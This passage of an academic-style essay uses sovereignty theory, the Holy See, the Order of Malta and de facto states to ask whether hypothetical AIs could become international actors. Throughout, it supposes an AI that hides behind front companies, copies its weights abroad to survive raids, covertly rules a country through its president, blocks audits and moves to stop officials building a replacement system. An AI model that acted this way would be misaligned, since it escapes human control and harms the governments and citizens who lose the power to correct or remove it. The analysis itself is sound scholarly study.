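The self-sustaining AI lacks Westphalian sovereignty because Krasner's definition concerns authority within a territory, and this AI has no territory or population to govern. It would still satisfy Waltz's definition of a sovereign, since nobody gives it orders.

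An AI that moves money and copies of itself abroad does not thereby gain interdependence sovereignty, which is control over what crosses a border. A smuggler who crosses a border unnoticed does not control it either. The rogue and self-sustaining AIs would instead reduce the interdependence sovereignty of states.

The governing AI can restrict payments abroad through the central bank and close roads through police dispatch. It has only as much control over the border as the state does, which may not be much after a civil war. Its domestic sovereignty consists of control without legal authority, which the president still holds.

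### An AI behind a recognized government

If the AI has run the small country for three years, the country still has its international legal sovereignty, because a state survives a change in who governs it. Other governments also have a practical reason to keep recognizing it. Krasner argues that European states recognized very weak governments in their former colonies because they needed someone to make agreements with, and the president meets the same need.

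Whether the country still has Westphalian sovereignty depends partly on who controls the AI. If a foreign government runs it from abroad, the country is much like Greece under the debt commission. If the cabinet owns the machines and could replace the AI next month, the AI is only a powerful adviser.

It is harder to classify an AI that runs on computers in the capital, answers to nobody and cannot be removed. Krasner's outsiders are mostly foreign states, lenders and international organizations, and this AI is none of them. One could compare it to a homegrown dictator, whose rule leaves a country's Westphalian sovereignty intact, except that the AI does not come from the country's population and could continue elsewhere if someone copied its weights abroad. These differences are a good reason to treat it as an outside authority, although Krasner's definition does not settle the question.

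The president may have invited the AI in. On Krasner's account, a state can give up Westphalian sovereignty voluntarily, as members of the European Union did when they accepted a common court. But EU members can leave, as Britain did in 2020. Officials in the small country who tried to withdraw from the arrangement would stop getting paid, so the arrangement is more like Soviet control of Poland.

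In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) uses Chinese history to explain how a ruler can lose power without losing office. After the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380, no emperor could read all the incoming reports alone, and secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each one. The emperor could reject a draft, but that meant working through the problem again, so the draft usually became the decision. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who carried documents gained power by choosing which ones the emperor saw first. An AI that drafts decrees and ranks reports would have the roles of both the secretaries and the eunuchs.

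Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that more capable and digitized governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of AI. He suggests these governments absorb failures internally, out of public view. The same result would appear if they had fewer failures, so it is weak evidence that rulers are losing power.

Niu's mechanism does not require the AI to have any aims. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which he discusses, a risk-scoring algorithm marked families as likely fraudsters, partly because of dual nationality. Officials could in theory review the files, but in practice the label determined how the state treated these families. The algorithm had great influence over them even though it had no aims. A president could likewise become a figurehead without any new actor taking over.

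Whether the AI or the state is the actor therefore depends on the AI's aims. Krasner argues that realists could not explain Czechoslovakia's dealings with the Soviet Union after 1968 as those of an independent state, because Moscow had imposed institutions and personnel on it. An analyst who wanted to predict Czechoslovak policy would have done better to study Moscow. Similarly, an analyst of the small country would do better to study the AI if it regularly imposed aims that nobody else in the government shared.

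For example, a neighbor might offer a trade agreement that the president and cabinet want, on condition that foreign inspectors can audit the central bank. If the AI blocks the agreement to hide its purchases of computing power, and blocks a revised version a month later, the refusal is the AI's act, carried out through the state. If the AI instead drafts the agreement as the cabinet asked, the state is the actor and the AI is part of its civil service. The state and the AI could both be actors if the president still decided some matters, such as how to use an army that the AI did not pay.

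Foreign negotiators would then have to persuade the AI and get the president's signature. The treaty would normally bind the country even after the AI was removed. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by threatening the state's representative, as when German leaders threatened the Czechoslovak president Emil Hácha in 1939 until he signed his country over to Germany. A later government could try to invoke this rule if the AI had threatened the president personally, but probably not if the president had approved its drafts out of habit.

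The AI's hold on the country would still depend on people, since it rules by paying them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for taxes, labor and military service, and that even autocrats need some acquiescence from the public. Police officers in the small country could refuse to go where the dispatch system sent them, but they would have much less leverage if machines could do their work.

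### Early attempts to connect AI and sovereignty

In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) made an early attempt to treat AI systems as possible rulers. They study "global governors", the states, companies and other bodies that exercise power across borders, and distinguish three kinds of power. Instrumental power is direct influence over decisions, structural power comes from a position that lets its holder set the agenda, and discursive power shapes what people want. Most of their examples concern governments and companies that use AI, but they also consider AI agents that might choose military targets, trade shares or decide asylum claims with no human taking part.

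High-speed trading programs probably contributed to the 2010 "flash crash", when the Dow Jones index briefly fell by about 1,000 points, but like the Dutch algorithm, they had no aims of their own. Srivastava and Bullock describe something closer to the governing AI when they warn that a misaligned system could pursue goals that neither states nor companies control, which would give the phrase "sovereign AI" an entirely different meaning.

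Srivastava and Bullock also separate sovereignty as an institution from sovereignty as a practice. As an institution, sovereignty is a status that its holders deny to others. The largest technology companies are richer than most states, but none can join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty. In practice, private bodies already do much of what people expect of sovereigns, as when contractors fight wars. Srivastava and Bullock conclude from this history that mixtures of public and private power can support a sovereign but seldom gain sovereign status themselves. A governing AI would probably also do much of what sovereigns do without gaining that status.

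Later writers have mostly used "AI sovereignty" to mean a state's control over AI. *Sovereign AI* (2025) cites Srivastava and Bullock's challenge to the state-centered model, but is about how India can protect sensitive infrastructure while using foreign technology. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies Krasner's four meanings directly, again with states as the holders. Rules that keep data inside a country serve interdependence sovereignty. South Korea's wish for its own language models is partly about Westphalian sovereignty, because OpenAI's GPT-4 had described South Korean-governed islands as disputed with Japan.

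Yew and colleagues also warn that companies now sell "sovereign" AI to governments, and compare this with the concessions through which foreign oil companies gained control over land in the Middle East. A government that bought such a system to become more independent could end up depending on the seller. The small country might have acquired its payroll and police software this way, long before anyone thought of the software as a ruler.

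## Whether an actor needs territory: the Holy See and the Order of Malta

The self-sustaining AI has no territory, so it could not be a state under the Montevideo criteria or have Westphalian sovereignty in Krasner's sense. But two Catholic institutions have gone long periods without territory while still dealing with governments. The Holy See, the central authority of the Catholic Church, had none between 1870 and 1929. The Order of Malta, a religious order that runs hospitals and does relief work, has had none since 1798. Both kept an international standing that most companies and churches have never had.

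### The Holy See without the Papal States

The popes ruled part of central Italy, known as the Papal States, for more than a thousand years. On September 20, 1870, the Italian army took Rome, the last of this territory, and Pope Pius IX withdrew into the Vatican palace, which the army left alone. In May 1871 Italy passed the Law of Guarantees, which declared the pope's person inviolable and acknowledged his right to send and receive envoys. Pius rejected the law, which parliament could later repeal.

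Other governments mostly treated the Holy See as they had before. Margittay-Mészáros writes in *Questions Concerning the International Status of the Holy See* that envoys to the pope and the pope's envoys abroad stayed in office. The Holy See made agreements with Switzerland in 1884, Portugal in 1886 and Colombia in 1887. It also gained new partners, including Argentina, with which it lists relations since 1877 (Holy See, 2001). In 1885 Pope Leo XIII mediated between Germany and Spain, which both claimed the Caroline Islands in the Pacific.

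According to Margittay-Mészáros, this continuity existed because the Papal States had never had diplomatic relations of their own. Foreign envoys had always come to the pope and the Holy See. Even an 1850 treaty on shipping on the river Po, which affected papal ports, named the pope as the party and not the Papal States. So when the Italian army took the land, the party that had signed the treaties remained.

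Lawyers disagreed about what legal status this gave the Holy See. Oppenheim gave it a "quasi international position", meaning that states treated it as an international person although it was not one. Kunz held that it had never been a state but had always been an international person. Morss (2015), in *The International Legal Status of the Vatican/Holy See Complex*, takes the most skeptical view. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they think the law requires it. Morss argues that nothing obliged governments or popes to exchange envoys, and that papal diplomacy served the Church's mission, so the practice was courtesy and not law.

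This argument would count equally against states, because no state has to exchange ambassadors with any other. France could close its embassy in Peru without breaking the law, and Peru would still be an international person. Legal protection for the pope's envoys while they served would be better evidence of legal status, and *On the status of the holy see in international law* maintains that they had it under general international law. Morss has a stronger case on his main point, that the Holy See should not be called a state. Even if he were right about the law, the Holy See would still have been an actor, since it had its own aims and pursued them in dealings with governments.

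The Holy See lost some influence when it lost Rome. Italy, which now surrounded the pope, could not end his diplomacy, but it could keep his representatives out of important meetings. It kept them out of the Hague peace conference of 1899. In a secret treaty of 1915, Britain, France and Russia promised to support Italy in excluding the Holy See from the negotiations that would end the First World War.

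### The Holy See and Vatican City

Italy and the Holy See settled their dispute in the Lateran Treaty of February 11, 1929, which created Vatican City, a state of less than half a square kilometer. The Holy See governs Vatican City but is legally distinct from it. According to Germelmann, the Holy See's legal personality comes from centuries-old custom, while Vatican City is a state in order to secure the Holy See's independence.

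Foreign ambassadors represent their countries at the Holy See, not at Vatican City. The Holy See also signs most treaties in its own name, as the head of a worldwide church. Vatican City has few features of an ordinary country. Most of its citizens hold citizenship because of their jobs and lose it when they leave those jobs, and Morss notes that nobody would become stateless by losing it.

As of January 2026, the Holy See had diplomatic relations with 184 states, the European Union and the Order of Malta, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Informative Note on the diplomatic relations of the Holy See* (2026). It is also a permanent observer at the United Nations. People who said that Catholic clergy had sexually abused them tried to sue the Holy See in Belgium, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights upheld its immunity from lawsuits. In *The Immunity of the Holy See*, Pasquet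 and Ryngaert describe the ruling as the first by an international court on this immunity, and ask whether a rule made for states should protect a body that is not a state.

The present figures are weak evidence about territory, because governments may take the Holy See seriously because it has Vatican City. The 59 years before 1929, when it had no sovereign territory, are better evidence. But even then the popes had a building that Italian police did not enter, and they held out for land for two generations. Margittay-Mészáros argues that the Holy See's sovereignty does not legally depend on territory, but accepts that in practice territory guarantees its freedom to operate.

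### The Order of Malta after Malta

The Order of Malta began in the eleventh century as a group that cared for pilgrims in Jerusalem. It became a military power, ruled Rhodes until the Ottomans expelled it, and ruled Malta from 1530. Napoleon took the island in June 1798. Britain agreed in the 1802 Treaty of Amiens to return Malta to the Order, but kept the island. The Order settled in Rome in 1834 and returned to medical work.

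The Order now has no territory, although Italy treats its two headquarters buildings in Rome much like embassies. In September 2026 it had diplomatic relations with 118 countries, according to the Order's *L'Ordre de Malte étend son réseau diplomatique* (2026). The Order's *Passports* states that about 500 of its diplomatic passports are in circulation, along with about 50 service passports for aid workers and officials in dangerous areas. A diplomatic passport expires when its holder leaves office.

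The Order has been an observer at the United Nations since 1994. This is limited evidence of its standing, because the United Nations lists it in a different category from the Holy See, together with the Red Cross and the International Olympic Committee.

Many important states do not have diplomatic relations with the Order. The Order of Malta's *Bilateral relations* lists 115 partners, and the United States, China, India and Japan are not among them. Britain, France, Belgium and Canada have only "official relations" with the Order, a lower level of contact. Within the European Union, 19 of the 27 members have diplomatic relations with it, according to *Grand Chancellor of the Sovereign Order of Malta at Villa Europa*, a notice from the Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

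Italian courts have gone further than most governments. In 1935 Italy's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, reasoned that bodies other than states could have an international personality limited to their functions, and that the Order was one such body. In 1974 the same court compared the Order to a foreign state without territory and held that nobody could sue it in Italy over activities that served its public purposes. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow these decisions, and an American court would have less reason to, because the United States has no diplomatic relations with the Order.

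### How independent the Order is

The Order's dispute with the papacy shows how little independence an entity with ambassadors may have. In December 2016 its head, Grand Master Matthew Festing, dismissed the grand chancellor, Albrecht von Boeselager, who ran its foreign relations. They had fallen out over condoms that the Order's aid agency had distributed in Myanmar. Pope Francis set up a commission to investigate, but Festing refused to cooperate because he considered the dismissal an internal act of a sovereign government. Festing resigned in January 2017 at Francis's request, and Boeselager got his job back.

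Francis then ordered a reform of the Order. He later gave his delegate, Cardinal Silvano Tomasi, full power to approve a new constitution and replace the Order's government, as Exaudi's *Order of Malta, Full Authority to Cardinal Tomasi* reports. In January 2022 Boeselager said he had received assurances that the Order's sovereignty was not in danger, according to the Catholic News Agency.

On September 3, 2022, the pope issued the constitution himself, removed the Order's senior officers, including Boeselager, dissolved its governing council, and named a provisional council of 13 people. In *Decree for the Sovereign Military Hospitaller Order of Saint John of Jerusalem*, Francis (2022) justified this by quoting a 1953 ruling by a court of cardinals on the Order's status. The court had held that the Order's sovereignty was "functional", meaning that it existed to help the Order do its work,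 and that it did not include all the powers of a full sovereign. Francis concluded that the Order, as a religious order, depends on the Holy See.

Under the Order of Malta's *Constitutional Charter and Code* (2022), the Order is a subject of international law, but the pope confirms the election of each grand master, and the Holy See must approve any amendment. In April 2026, at the grand master's request, Pope Leo XIV approved changes to five articles of the constitution and nine of the code. Several of these changes, set out in the Order's *Rescriptum ex audientia Sanctissimi* (2026), concern how many days a year members must spend on spiritual exercises. Few sovereign governments need a foreign ruler's consent for rules of that kind. *Pope holds talks with Order of Malta leadership over reform dispute* (Limbu, 2026) reports that some members worry that the reform has reduced the Order's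 historic autonomy.

The Order's defenders can reply that the pope acted as the knights' religious superior and left their diplomacy alone. The constitution does state that the Order's religious nature does not affect its international rights. But in 2022 the pope chose the new grand chancellor, to whom the Order's ambassadors report. The Order would therefore score fairly high on recognition and rather low on autonomy under the criteria from the study of the European Union.

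This does not seem to have deterred governments, since the Order was still adding diplomatic partners in 2026. An AI could likewise have embassies while its developer kept the power to replace its instructions, so recognition would be poor evidence that it was pursuing its own aims.

### Why governments kept dealing with them

Historical continuity only partly explains the status of the Holy See and the Order of Malta. Both once ruled land, and on this explanation governments kept treating them as before. That explains why the Red Cross committee, which never ruled anywhere, has narrower rights. But Algeria opened relations with the Holy See in 1972, and South Sudan has relations with the Order. Neither country existed as a state when the popes ruled central Italy or the knights ruled Malta, so neither could have been continuing an earlier practice. Past rule is also not enough to secure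 this status. The Teutonic Order, another order of crusading knights, once governed Prussia and still exists as a Catholic religious order, but it has no embassies.

If continuity is the main reason the Holy See and the Order of Malta kept their standing after losing territory, their precedent would not help a self-sustaining AI that had never governed anyone. It might help the governing AI. If rebels drove that AI out of the small country after decades of open rule, governments that had exchanged ambassadors with it might keep doing so for a while.

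Another explanation is that governments find these institutions useful, though usefulness alone seldom earns diplomatic status. The Order offers to mediate disputes and uses its embassies to support its relief work. Its agreement with Britain covers disaster response, public health and help for refugees, according to The Catholic Network's *Order of Malta and UK establish official relations*. The Holy See mediated between Argentina and Chile when they nearly went to war over islands in the Beagle Channel in 1978. Doctors Without Borders is at least as useful in an epidemic, but it has no ambassadors because governments can get its help without exchanging them.

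An AI that only sold programming work should therefore expect contracts rather than diplomatic standing. An AI would have a better chance of diplomatic standing if its service required independence from every government, as inspecting weapons sites for rival powers would. Even then, states could have an international organization run the AI and give the standing to the organization.

*The Legal Status of the Holy See* (Ryngaert 2012) bases the Holy See's legal personality on its "spiritual sovereignty" as the center of the Catholic Church. A government with millions of Catholic citizens has a reason to talk to the pope, whose guidance they follow, whether or not he holds territory. This reasoning fits the Holy See much better than the Order, which has about 13,000 members. It also does not explain why other world religions have no comparable status. *Atypical international status of the Holy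 See* (Bathon 2001) concludes that no other religion could use the Holy See as a model for gaining acceptance in international affairs.

On this explanation, an AI would need many people who trusted its judgment and would act on it against their government's wishes. A popular chatbot might acquire such a following. The self-sustaining AI could not gain one while it hid behind front companies, because its customers would not know it existed.

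Finally, both institutions may have kept their status because they became harmless. The pope lost his army in 1870, and the Order describes itself as neutral and non-political. An ambassador to either costs a government little and creates no military threat. Harmlessness cannot be the whole explanation, since most harmless organizations have no embassies, but it helps explain why some governments broke off relations with the Holy See when they were in conflict with the Church. Germany closed its mission in the 1870s, when Bismarck thought the Church was turning Catholics against the new German state. France broke off relations in 1904 during a conflict over the Church's place in public life. Both countries restored relations after these conflicts had eased.

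If states recognize actors because they are harmless, a weak AI with a modest charitable purpose would have the best chance of recognition, and an AI able to shut down power grids would have the worst. Waltz's theory would suggest the reverse, because in it an actor matters more as its power grows.

No single explanation fits both institutions. Their continuous history probably made them eligible for a status that was closed to newcomers, and new states could easily accept them because they were useful and harmless. A self-sustaining AI could try to be useful, but it has no such history, and governments would probably not consider it harmless once they learned that nobody could shut it down.

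### Whether a new and feared entity could gain the same standing

The Holy See and the Order of Malta show that an entity can be an international legal person and exchange ambassadors without territory. Both still had a safe place to work, however, so they are not evidence that an entity can manage without one. The popes had the Vatican palace and the Order has its buildings in Rome, and Italy chose to leave them alone. An AI would need the same restraint from every country where it kept servers, or enough copies elsewhere to survive a raid.

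Neither institution was new or frightening when it lost its land, so their cases are weak evidence of how governments would treat a new and frightening AI. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) is a closer comparison. It was founded in 1964, and some of its member groups hijacked airliners and killed civilians. The United Nations General Assembly still made it an observer in 1974, and many governments let it open offices in their capitals. Its fighters controlled parts of southern Lebanon for some years, but it kept its standing after Israel forced its leaders to leave for Tunis in 1982.

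The PLO gained this standing because most members of the General Assembly, many of them recently colonies themselves, accepted that it represented a people with a right to a state of their own. An AI could not make that argument for its own instances unless governments first came to regard them as a people. The PLO also could not have defeated the larger states that dealt with it, and there seems to be no case of states sending ambassadors to a landless newcomer that they thought might overpower them. If states thought an AI might overpower them, they might bargain with it because they had to, but refuse it any formal status.

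## Whether power can last without recognition: de facto states and unrecognized authorities

Governments already bargain with authorities they refuse to grant formal status. Many are de facto states, which govern a territory and population and seek independence but lack general recognition. Northern Cyprus, for example, has run its own courts, schools and elections for decades, although only Turkey recognizes it. If power can last this long without general recognition, an AI might become an actor without any government's consent.

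### What counts as a de facto state

Scott Pegg, in *On the margins* (1997), describes the de facto state as almost the inverse of what the political scientist Robert Jackson called a "quasi-state". A quasi-state has a seat at the United Nations but may barely govern beyond its capital, while a de facto state governs without international recognition. In the 1990s, Somalia was close to being a quasi-state and Somaliland a de facto state.

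The study of de facto states began with Pegg's definition in *International Society and the De Facto State* (1998), which Kosienkowski quotes in full in *Four Problems of De Facto State Studies* (2022). Under this definition, a de facto state has an organized political leadership that rose to power through "some degree of indigenous capacity" and receives popular support. It can provide government services to a given population in a specific territory, and has kept effective control there "for a significant time". It also considers itself able to enter into relations with other states, and seeks full independence and widespread recognition.

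Nina Caspersen's *Unrecognized States* (2012) sets more exact thresholds. The entity must have lasted at least two years and must control at least two-thirds of the territory it claims, including the main city and key regions. It must have declared independence or clearly shown that it wants independence, and at most a few states may recognize it. Lancaster University's *The Politics of Unrecognised States* also sets a two-year minimum, and accepts a referendum as proof that an entity wants independence. Kosienkowski reports that Shpend Kursani objected to the two-thirds rule because no theory explains why an entity with slightly less land would behave differently. The two-year rule is just as arbitrary, though some minimum is needed to distinguish a government from an army passing through.

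These choices greatly affect the count. *Does recognition matter?* (2024) applies a strict definition by the political scientist Pål Kolstø and finds eight de facto states at the end of 2020. In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, Mylonas (2019) counts 25. Kosienkowski submitted an article to a journal that listed 13. The two reviewers agreed that five qualified and two did not, but disagreed about the other six.

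### How many survive

*De Facto States in International Politics (1945–2011)* (Florea, 2014) introduced a dataset of 34 de facto states. To be included, an entity had to lie within a recognized country, not be a colony, and seek some degree of separation from that country. It also had to hold territory by force without the government's permission, provide at least basic governance, and last at least 24 months.

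In a follow-up article, *De Facto States: Survival and Disappearance* (2017), Florea compared how these cases turned out. Some, such as Northern Cyprus, survived. Sri Lanka retook Tamil Eelam by force in 2009, Aceh rejoined Indonesia through a peace agreement, and Eritrea became a recognized state. Florea attributes much of the difference to outside military help, how much the separatists governed, how divided they were, and how many groups within the parent state (the recognized state that claims the territory) could veto a decision.

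Outside troops and a working administration make it harder for the parent state to retake the territory. Groups with a veto can block the concessions that peaceful reunification would require, so the standoff continues. Divisions among the separatists have a less predictable effect, because they make the separatists easier to defeat but also harder to make peace with.

Mylonas, who builds mostly on Florea's work, compares the 25 survivors with more than ten that had disappeared since 1945 and only three that had become recognized states. The two-year minimum excludes the quickest failures, which makes power without recognition look more durable. The Kurdish republic of Mahabad, for example, lasted less than a year before the Iranian army retook it in 1946. The data therefore show how established authorities fare, but give little evidence about whether a new one, such as an AI that had just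 taken control of something, would become established.

### What keeps a de facto state alive

Seven of the eight de facto states in *Does recognition matter?* had a patron, a recognized state that backed them. Sosnowski (2025), in *Państwa de facto*, explains that a patron, unlike a state that merely deals with such an entity, guarantees its security, which deters the parent state from attacking. Russia, for example, stationed about 4,000 troops in Abkhazia, which broke away from Georgia in the 1990s. Most de facto states thus survive without recognition because a recognized state protects them.

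Patrons usually want influence in return. In 2015 a retired Russian general became chief of Abkhazia's general staff, and three years later a serving Russian general replaced him. Alexander Cooley and Lincoln Mitchell argue that Abkhazia lost much of its real independence after Russia recognized it in 2008. Thomas Ambrosio and William Lange reply that Abkhazia could still win concessions. During treaty negotiations in 2014, it insisted that Russia drop a plan for a common defense infrastructure under Russian command. A government fully under Russian control could not have refused, so Abkhazia seems to have kept some aims of its own despite its dependence.

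Somaliland survived without a patron, largely because Somalia had no army capable of retaking it. Elsewhere, a military stalemate protects a de facto state for as long as the parent state expects the losses from an attack to outweigh the value of the territory.

A de facto state also needs an income. Companies in Transnistria, a Russian-backed strip of eastern Moldova, can register with the Moldovan authorities and sell their goods to the European Union. Somaliland exports livestock to the Gulf and brought in a Dubai company, DP World, to run its main port. Foreign buyers and investors can do business in both territories without their governments recognizing either as a state.

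### How Nagorno-Karabakh collapsed

The republic that local Armenians declared in Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region of Azerbaijan, had a patron, a front line and its own government, but it still collapsed. Armenian forces had won a war over the region by 1994 and also held the surrounding districts as a buffer. Armenia supplied money and soldiers but never recognized the republic.

Azerbaijan spent much of its oil revenue on its army, and in autumn 2020 it retook the surrounding districts and part of the region in 44 days. Russia then sent about 2,000 peacekeepers. In December 2022 Azerbaijani protesters blocked the only road to Armenia, and Azerbaijan's government later set up a checkpoint there, so food and medicine ran short. Azerbaijan attacked again on September 19, 2023. Neither Armenia nor the Russian peacekeepers defended the republic, and its leaders surrendered the next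 day. More than 100,000 people, nearly all of the region's Armenians, fled to Armenia, and the republic's president signed a decree dissolving its institutions.

Recognition might not have saved Nagorno-Karabakh, since Russia invaded Ukraine even though nearly every state recognized it. But Azerbaijan could describe its attack on Nagorno-Karabakh as an antiterrorist operation on its own territory, and even Armenia's government had by then acknowledged that the territory was Azerbaijan's. For almost 30 years the republic had governed people, fought and negotiated, which made it an actor by most tests in use. It lost its power once Azerbaijan had grown stronger and its own protectors would no longer fight.

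### Dealing with an authority without recognizing it

Diplomats use the phrase "engagement without recognition" for official dealings with an entity whose status they reject. In *Engagement without recognition*, Ker-Lindsay (2015) finds that governments can have extensive dealings of this kind because recognition depends on intent. For example, the United States and East Germany both joined the nuclear test ban treaty of 1963, but this did not count as recognition because President Kennedy said that his government did not intend to recognize East Germany.

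To make clear that they do not intend recognition, officials usually avoid titles such as "president" and prefer to meet in places like a party headquarters rather than a presidential palace. In the early 1970s the United States and China, which did not yet have diplomatic relations, ran liaison offices that were embassies in all but name. According to Ker-Lindsay, however, appointing an ambassador or opening an embassy does amount to recognition.

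Meetings of several states are more delicate because attending one can suggest statehood. Serbia and Kosovo agreed in 2012 that Kosovo would appear at regional meetings with an asterisk after its name. The asterisk refers to a footnote that leaves Kosovo's status open, and Serbia has generally been willing to attend on these terms.

The agreement that the United States signed with the Taliban in Doha on February 29, 2020 shows how much a government can promise to a party it does not recognize. The text calls the Taliban the Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan, their own name for their government, and adds each time that the emirate is "not recognized by the United States as a state". The United States promised to withdraw all its troops within 14 months. The Taliban promised to stop Al Qaeda and other groups from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies, and to begin talks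 with other Afghans. The recognized Afghan government did not sign, although the agreement provided for the release of up to 5,000 prisoners whom that government held.

The Taliban mostly kept their promise not to attack American troops during the withdrawal, which helped them win, and they took Kabul in August 2021. In July 2022 an American drone killed Al Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in a house in Kabul. The Taliban had apparently broken the promise that mattered most to Washington after the withdrawal. Each side accused the other of breaking the agreement, and no court had authority to decide between them. A similar agreement with an AI would carry the same risk of being broken once it was no longer useful, because governments could enforce it only by granting or withholding benefits.

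### Recognition after years of control

The Taliban then governed Afghanistan for almost four years before any state recognized their government. Without recognition, they lost access to about $7 billion of the central bank's reserves, which the United States froze. Other governments still dealt with them. In January 2024 China accepted an ambassador from the Taliban while suggesting that recognition would come later, so it crossed Ker-Lindsay's line without admitting that it had recognized them. This was easier because the dispute was over who governed Afghanistan, not whether it was a state.

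Russia became the first country to recognize the Taliban government on July 3, 2025, and pointed to opportunities for cooperation in energy, transport and counterterrorism. That December, Israel recognized Somaliland, accepting a new state rather than a new government in an existing one.

Both decisions came after long periods of effective control, which fits the view that recognition only acknowledges power. But neither authority had become much more powerful in the months before, so the timing depended mainly on what Russia and Israel wanted. States can also withdraw recognition. *The Diplomacy of State Derecognition* describes Taiwan losing diplomatic partners under pressure from China, and Taiwan's control over its territory did not change when they left. Payler, in *Beyond Recognition*, therefore measures the external legitimacy of 31 de facto states by degree instead of sorting them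 into recognized and unrecognized.

### What an AI would need in order to last

The governing AI would not be a de facto state, because it is not trying to separate territory from the country. If it removed the president and ruled openly, it would be more like the Taliban after 2021. Other governments would probably refuse to recognize it but still send officials to discuss aid, refugees and trade. As long as it rules through the president, it does not need to rely on such unofficial contacts, because the president's government is already recognized.

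The governing AI's patron would be a foreign state that supplied its chips and threatened to retaliate against anyone who attacked the AI's data center. A company that only sold it spare parts would be a supplier, not a patron. The patron would probably ask for influence, as Russia did in Abkhazia, and might insist that its engineers have access to the machines.

The population would be the people of the country, whose work keeps the power stations running. Pegg's definition requires popular support, and officials who obey to get paid do not clearly provide it. An AI that a foreign company installed would also struggle to show indigenous capacity.

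The disruption caused by removing the AI, such as weeks without wages or police dispatch, would protect it much as a front line protects a de facto state. Officials could weaken that protection by quietly building a second payroll system, just as rearmament made it easier for Azerbaijan to attack, so the AI would have a strong motive to stop them.

The self-sustaining AI fails all these definitions because it has no territory, but the same mechanisms could help it survive. A government could be its patron by sheltering some of the AI's servers and warning others not to touch them. Without a patron, the AI would be like Somaliland, safe only as long as nobody able to remove it tried to. Its customers and landlords would provide income, as a population does for a state, but they would have no loyalty to it and might leave once they learned what it was.

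The difficulty of raiding a dozen countries at once would protect the AI. Coordinated raids are possible, however. In January 2021, police from eight countries jointly took over the servers of Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented out. Emotet was spreading again by that November, but it had human operators who could rebuild it. The AI would have to rely on any copies the police had missed.

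### An actor that does not want to be recognized

Most de facto states want to join the system of states, which gives other governments leverage over them. Caspersen calls statehood "the top prize" because it protects the inhabitants and brings the leaders prestige and power. In 2004, the Turkish Cypriot authorities set aside their claim to independence while the United Nations was promoting a plan to reunite Cyprus, and resumed it only after Greek Cypriot voters rejected the plan. Somaliland's supporters regularly cite its competitive elections as a reason to recognize it. An AI might not care about membership, and would then lack this reason for restraint.

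But the desire for recognition is neither universal nor very strong. Kosienkowski notes that Transnistria and South Ossetia, commonly listed by scholars as de facto states, pursued goals other than independence, such as joining another state or keeping things as they were. *Does recognition matter?* reports that Charles King suggested in 2001 that some leaders may even prefer legal limbo because it makes smuggling easier. The Taliban wanted recognition, but they kept girls out of secondary school and later barred women from universities, although many governments had told them that girls' education was a condition for recognition.

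The Islamic State is the clearest example of an authority that rejected the international order altogether. Mylonas calls it an "unbounded" de facto state because its ideology sought to disrupt that entire order and it accepted no fixed borders. At its height it taxed and policed millions of people in Iraq and Syria, so it was certainly an actor. But it had no patron, and it threatened so many governments that rivals such as the United States and Iran fought it at the same time. It lost the last of its territory in Syria in March 2019. Its defeat suggests that an authority needs recognition less than it needs someone willing to tolerate it.

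An AI might not want recognition, yet be less hostile than the Islamic State. It might only want electricity, chips and a promise that police would leave its servers alone. Governments could offer these without recognizing it and withdraw them quickly if it attacked someone. The threat of losing them might restrain it more than the distant prospect of diplomatic recognition.

This leverage depends on knowing that the AI exists and on controlling something it needs. A de facto state cannot hide, because it has to govern people openly, but the self-sustaining AI could hide behind front companies and buy its electricity like any other customer. A government could hardly bargain with the AI until someone traced those purchases to it.

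## Which entity would be the actor when an AI runs as many copies

Suppose investigators trace the electricity purchases, and a government writes to the self-sustaining AI through one of its front companies. The government offers to leave the servers alone if the AI stays out of the power grid, and the instance that handles the mail accepts. Ten thousand other instances of the same model are running, and none has seen the letter. It is unclear whether the government has an agreement with all of them or only with the instance that accepted, which will stop running by the evening.

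International relations scholars have faced a version of this difficulty before. In 1961 the political scientist J. David Singer called it the level-of-analysis problem. An observer can study the parts or the whole, and the choice affects the findings. Studying the international system as a whole tends to make states look more alike than they are, while studying them one at a time tends to exaggerate their differences. Singer wanted scholars to choose a level deliberately and keep to it throughout a study, but he did not think either level was the correct one.

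Singer could take the state for granted as one of the levels, but an AI system has no such default unit. There are at least six candidates:

- the weights
- one instance
- a team of instances that work together
- a lineage, meaning a series of copies in which new ones take over from old ones
- the persona, or character, that users meet
- the company together with its model

### What the name of a model refers to

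Philosophers have mostly asked what a single user is talking to. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), calls it a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning that people can interpret its behavior as if it had beliefs and desires. This is a low bar, and Chalmers admits that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment would meet it (quoted in Congdon, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, 2025). His argument is therefore about which entity would have the aims, if there are any.

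Chalmers considers four answers. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his reasons for rejecting one of them, the model. A model is an abstract mathematical object that does nothing until a computer runs it, and it does not change during a conversation. It also behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. A particular machine is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may pass from a server in New York to others in Texas and California, and each server handles many conversations at once.

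The third answer is a "virtual instance", which is one model running one conversation on whatever machines are free. Chalmers rejects this too, because a company can switch models mid-conversation, for example to send a hard question to a slower model, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. He settles on the "thread", a series of instances that each inherit the conversation record from the one before.

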